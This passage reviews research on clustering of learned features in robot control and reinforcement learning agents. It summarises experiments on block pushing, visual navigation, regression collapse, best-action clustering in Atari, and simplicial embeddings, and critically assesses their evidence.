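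In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) looked for the same pattern in robots that act from camera images. Their three measures are all zero under complete collapse. Let μ_c be the centre of class c, σ_c² its variance (roughly, the average squared distance of its points from the centre), and μ the average of all the features.

- *CDNV* is (σ_c² + σ_c′²) / 2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖², averaged over all pairs of classes. It is low if the classes are compact and far apart. Two classes with a variance of 1 and centres 4 apart have a CDNV of 2/32, or about 0.06.
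- *STDNorm* is the standard deviation of the lengths ‖μ_c − μ‖ divided by their average. It is zero if every centre is equally far from μ.
- *STDAngle* is the standard deviation of the cosines of the angles between the vectors μ_c − μ. It is zero if all the angles are equal.

A robot pushing a block can move in any direction, so it has no ready-made classes like those of an image classifier. Qi and colleagues defined eight classes by whether the target was left or right of the block, up or down from it, and clockwise or anticlockwise relative to it. All three measures fell as the robots learned from 500 demonstrations, so the features were clustering by these classes.

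The researchers also tried classes made by grouping the expert's actions with k-means. They chose five groups because that number had the highest silhouette score. For these classes, CDNV rose during training, even though the other two measures fell. The same features can therefore look more or less clustered depending on the classes the researcher chooses, just as a map can look tidy or mixed depending on how it is coloured.

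In one experiment, each robot had an encoder that turned images into features and a decoder that turned those features into actions. With a diffusion decoder, which starts with random actions and refines them step by step, the best robots scored about 70% on a measure of how well the block covered the target at the end. With an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences, as the decoder, the features clustered in a similar way but the robots performed much worse. The researchers trained each LSTM version only once, but the poor results fit earlier work on the same task. The LSTM robots' features seem to have been organised by something relevant, but the decoder failed to turn them into good actions.

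### Training for clusters first

With only 100 demonstrations, the clusters were weaker and the robots performed worse. To test whether stronger clusters would help, Qi and colleagues first trained the encoder for 50 passes through the data to reduce the three measures, then trained the encoder and decoder together for another 50. They gave the comparison robots ordinary training for all 100 passes.

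In simulation, the robots pushed blocks shaped like the letters in "ROBOT". For the letter O, which had a piece cut out to make its rotation visible, the average score rose from 0.423 to 0.720. It reached 0.769 with classes based on how the expert's next pushes moved the block. The smallest gains were on B, from 0.385 to about 0.5. With DINOv2, a different encoder, the score for O rose from 0.375 to 0.460, and the score for B hardly changed.

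The method also helped a real robot arm push a T-shaped block.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Clusters first |
|---|---|---|
| 50 demonstrations | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 demonstrations | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 200 demonstrations, cluttered table | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Any one of these differences could easily be chance, but together they make 21 successes out of 30 compared with 13.

This is good evidence that the extra training helped, but not that the clusters were the reason. To assign the classes, the researchers needed the block's exact position and angle, which they tracked on the real block with a printed marker. The comparison robots learned from images and actions alone. Information about which way the block had to move could have helped the encoder even without compact, evenly spaced clusters. A fairer test would give another encoder the same class labels and train it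 as an ordinary classifier.

### The same labels, arranged differently

Son, Kim and Seo (2026) later included such a test in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, though for a different task. They trained a wheeled robot to follow a route using camera images. They sorted the training images into five classes by the direction of the goal, from far left to far right, with an extra class for goals out of view. They first trained the encoder in one of several ways, then did the main training. Their own method makes each class compact and places the five centres in order along a line.

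| First stage of training | Success, indoor intersection (%) | Success, several outdoor intersections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 48 |
| Compact classes, evenly spaced as in neural collapse | 12 | 40 |
| Compact classes, in order along a line | 91 | 74 |
| Compact classes only | Not reported | 33 |
| Ordinary classification by direction | Not reported | 16 |

Each figure comes from 100 attempts, enough to show clearly that the ordered classes helped these trained robots, though another training run might give different figures. Neither the direction labels nor compact clusters were enough on their own. Ordinary classification used the direction labels but made the robot much worse.

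Son and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Slightly left and far left call for similar steering, but even spacing puts them as far apart as far left and far right. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain why even spacing helped the block-pushing robot, because some of that robot's eight classes are also more alike than others, differing only in, say, the direction of rotation.

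The number of direction classes also mattered. With three instead of five, success on the outdoor route fell to 2%, probably because each class then included situations that call for different turns. With seven, success was 50%, about the same as with no first stage. Son and colleagues suggest that, with seven classes, small errors in measuring the angle put too many images in the wrong class.

### Too much collapse

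The timing of the training also mattered. When Son and colleagues trained a robot for ordered clusters and good actions at the same time, it failed every attempt on an easy route. With ordinary training, the robot succeeded in 88% of attempts on that route. The two aims appear to have interfered with each other.

Complete collapse would also remove information that a robot needs. If the block-pushing robot's features collapsed to eight points, its decoder would receive only which of the eight classes applied. It couldn't distinguish between a block one centimetre from the target and one on the far side of the table. In both robot studies, the later training on actions could spread the features out again.

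Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) found signs of this loss of information in networks that imitate continuous movements (*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*). When they strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the features collapsed into fewer dimensions. The networks with the most collapsed features made larger errors on new data.

They explain this by comparing the number of independent ways the features and the actions can vary. If a robot arm must control two joints separately but all its features lie along a single curve, a smooth readout can produce only a curve of joint commands, so it cannot produce most combinations. For a simulated running cheetah with six-dimensional actions, performance was best when the features also varied in about six dimensions. Dong and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, since weight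 decay affects more than the features' dimension.

### Clusters by best action

In reinforcement learning, the natural way to group states is often by their best action. In *Imitate Optimal Policy*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked whether states with the same best action come to have the same features. They did in a car-racing game and in a small grid where the agent visited every state equally often and each action was best in the same number of states, but not in Breakout or Pong. Ordinary agents in the same study scored about 20 out of a maximum of 21 in Pong, so a good policy doesn't seem to require these shared features.

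The researchers then fixed the weights of the readout so that the actions were evenly spaced, and trained only the rest of the network, which encourages the features to cluster by action. Scores usually rose. With PPO and a small network, the final score in the game Qbert increased from 6,747 to 9,450. With TRPO, a related algorithm, it fell from 12,954 to 8,971. Small differences in their results are weak evidence, because some of the average scores they report for Pong are above 21, the maximum possible score.

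The benefit of the fixed readout also depended on exploration. When Zhou and colleagues added no random actions to PPO in Pong, the best score was 2.1 with the fixed readout and 3.1 without it. When they added a random action one time in ten, the best score was 21.6 with the fixed readout and 18.5 without it. Evenly spaced actions may be easier to tell apart, but the agent still has to discover which one is best.

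### Structure without chosen classes

Simplicial embeddings, the layer that Obando-Ceron and colleagues added to their agents, give features a particular form without deciding which states belong together. Within each group of features, the layer replaces each number z with

exp(z/τ) / Σ exp(z′/τ)

where the sum runs over all the numbers z′ in the group. The group (2, 1, 0) becomes (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) when τ is 1, and (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) when τ is 0.5. A lower τ makes the largest number dominate, so each group acts more like a choice between a few options.

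As on the humanoid tasks, the layer sped up learning for PPO agents playing 28 Atari games. It also raised their average returns. On the humanoid tasks, it helped most in the part of the agent that chooses actions, particularly just before the readout, and less in the part that estimates values.

To check whether the layer helped only by keeping the features small, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained other agents whose features they scaled to a length of 1. These agents learned more slowly and earned lower returns than agents with simplicial embeddings, so limiting the size of the features probably does not fully explain the benefit. Agents with several other common methods for stabilising training also learned more slowly and earned lower returns than those with simplicial embeddings.

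With only one group, learning tended to level off early, perhaps because a single group can't hold enough information. In PQN, which learns action values and has no separate network for choosing actions, the layer helped in some Atari games but gave no consistent improvement overall. The network learns for itself what each group represents, so the results don't show that features should cluster by position or by anything else a researcher might use to colour a map.

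### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement could arise because the agents had different weaknesses. Suppose a robot must identify its goal, identify its own position and turn both into the right movement, and its chances of doing these are 90%, 40% and 90%. It will succeed 32% of the time. Identifying the goal perfectly would raise this only to 36%, but identifying its position 90% of the time would raise it to 73%. The ant's results fit this pattern. The block-pushing robots had a different weakness, which was that their encoder could not develop strong clusters by itself from only 100 demonstrations.

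Better features help only if the rest of the network can use them. Exact distances became useful to the ant when its network processed them with cross-attention. The robots with LSTM decoders already had well-clustered features, so training for even tighter clusters would probably not have helped much.

The classes matter because the readout has to distinguish states that need different actions. In a maze with a fixed goal, two cells in the same room may need opposite moves if one is to the left of the door and the other is to the right. If an agent's features clustered tightly by room, its four-colour map would look excellent, but the agent could have the same trouble as the wheeled robot with only three directions.

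The orthogonality loss that Chua and colleagues tested comes closest of these interventions to changing what a position-coloured map displays. But it also separates distant places, so its effect on returns can't be attributed only to how it treats neighbouring places. A more direct experiment would train groups of agents with the same algorithm and the same strength of clustering, but cluster the features by room in one group, by best action in another and by randomly assigned labels in a third. If clustering by room helped in itself, the first group should earn higher returns than the third.
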